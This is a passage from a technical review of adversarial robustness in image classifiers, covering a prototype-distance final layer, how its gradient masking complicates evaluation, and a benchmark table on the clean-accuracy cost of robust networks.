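Wang argues that distances are less sensitive than the usual scores to changes in $h$. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the angle between $h$ and the weights for the correct class averages 67°. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and an attacker moves $h$ by 0.1 in the direction of the weights. The usual score, ignoring $b_i$, then changes by 25%. With a prototype at the same angle, the distance can change by at most 9%.

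But the answer depends on which class has the highest score, not on how much any one score changes in percentage terms. Squaring the distance gives

$$\lVert h-c_i\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2c_i\cdot h + \lVert c_i\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype belongs to the class with the largest $2c_i\cdot h-\lVert c_i\rVert^2$. This score is the output of an ordinary final layer with weights $2c_i$ and biases $-\lVert c_i\rVert^2$. An ordinary layer could make the same decisions once the prototypes are fixed, so any gain in robustness must come from how training sets the prototypes and hidden responses.

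The layer that Wang proposes updates its prototypes for each batch of images by blending long-term averages for each class with averages over the batch. It uses the original final layer's predictions to assign the batch's images to classes. Adding this layer to a CIFAR-10 network from Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. On a sample of 5,000 ImageNet images, it raised another network's robust accuracy from 58.3% to 60.6%. Using distances without the averaging and blending lowered that network's robust accuracy to 55.1%.

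Wang explains that this layer is difficult to test because a tiny change to an image can switch the original layer's answer. The switch abruptly moves the prototypes and can make gradient-based attacks unreliable, much like the jumps in k-winners-take-all. An earlier version used only averages over the current batch, and it appeared robust only because its gradients were masked.

For the final version, Wang therefore made adversarial images against two stand-in networks, one with the original final layer and one with a smoothed version of the new final layer. Wang also ran Square Attack and reported the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks.

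This is a serious attempt at an adaptive evaluation, but it still favours the new layer. The attacker can use exact gradients against the original network but relies on stand-ins to attack the network with the new layer, and images made against stand-ins may not transfer perfectly. The gradient-averaging attack that broke k-winners-take-all would be a useful further test.

### The cost in clean accuracy

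Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but not that of a comparable ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the difference between the two for 186 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. The table gives averages, with the differences in percentage points. The last column includes only robust networks for which there are published results from an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture.

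| Dataset and budget | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against matched ordinary networks | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 |

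The average loss is therefore between 3.5 and 17.5 points, or between 4 and 14 with exact matches. Bunzel matched 184 networks, but 94 of the matches were approximate. For example, the ordinary counterpart of a 70-layer wide residual network has 40 layers. The exact-match figure for CIFAR-100 comes from only ten networks.

The networks in these comparisons also differ in their training data. About a quarter of the CIFAR networks under the $\ell_\infty$ budget used extra images, which can raise clean accuracy. On the same data, adversarial training could therefore reduce clean accuracy by more than the table shows.

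Adversarial training appears to reduce accuracy on clean images less in large networks with smooth activations. Xie and colleagues trained the same architectures on ImageNet with and without adversarial examples. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 with SiLU activations was 7.1 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, but EfficientNet-L1, a much larger convolutional network, lost only 1.9 points (from 84.1% to 82.2%). After adversarial training, EfficientNet-L1 had 58.6% accuracy under PGD.

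When Bunzel compiled the figures in July 2026, the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024. MeanSparse networks had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack for all four combinations of dataset and budget, including 87.28% on CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_2$ budget. The ImageNet leader uses attention and the other three are wide residual networks. Leaderboard entries also differ in size and training, so this does not show that attention is better for large photographs.

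MeanSparse no longer leads under the $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when attacks use better gradients. On CIFAR-10, the 73.71% network from Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first again. Apart from its smooth activation function, it has a standard architecture from 2016.
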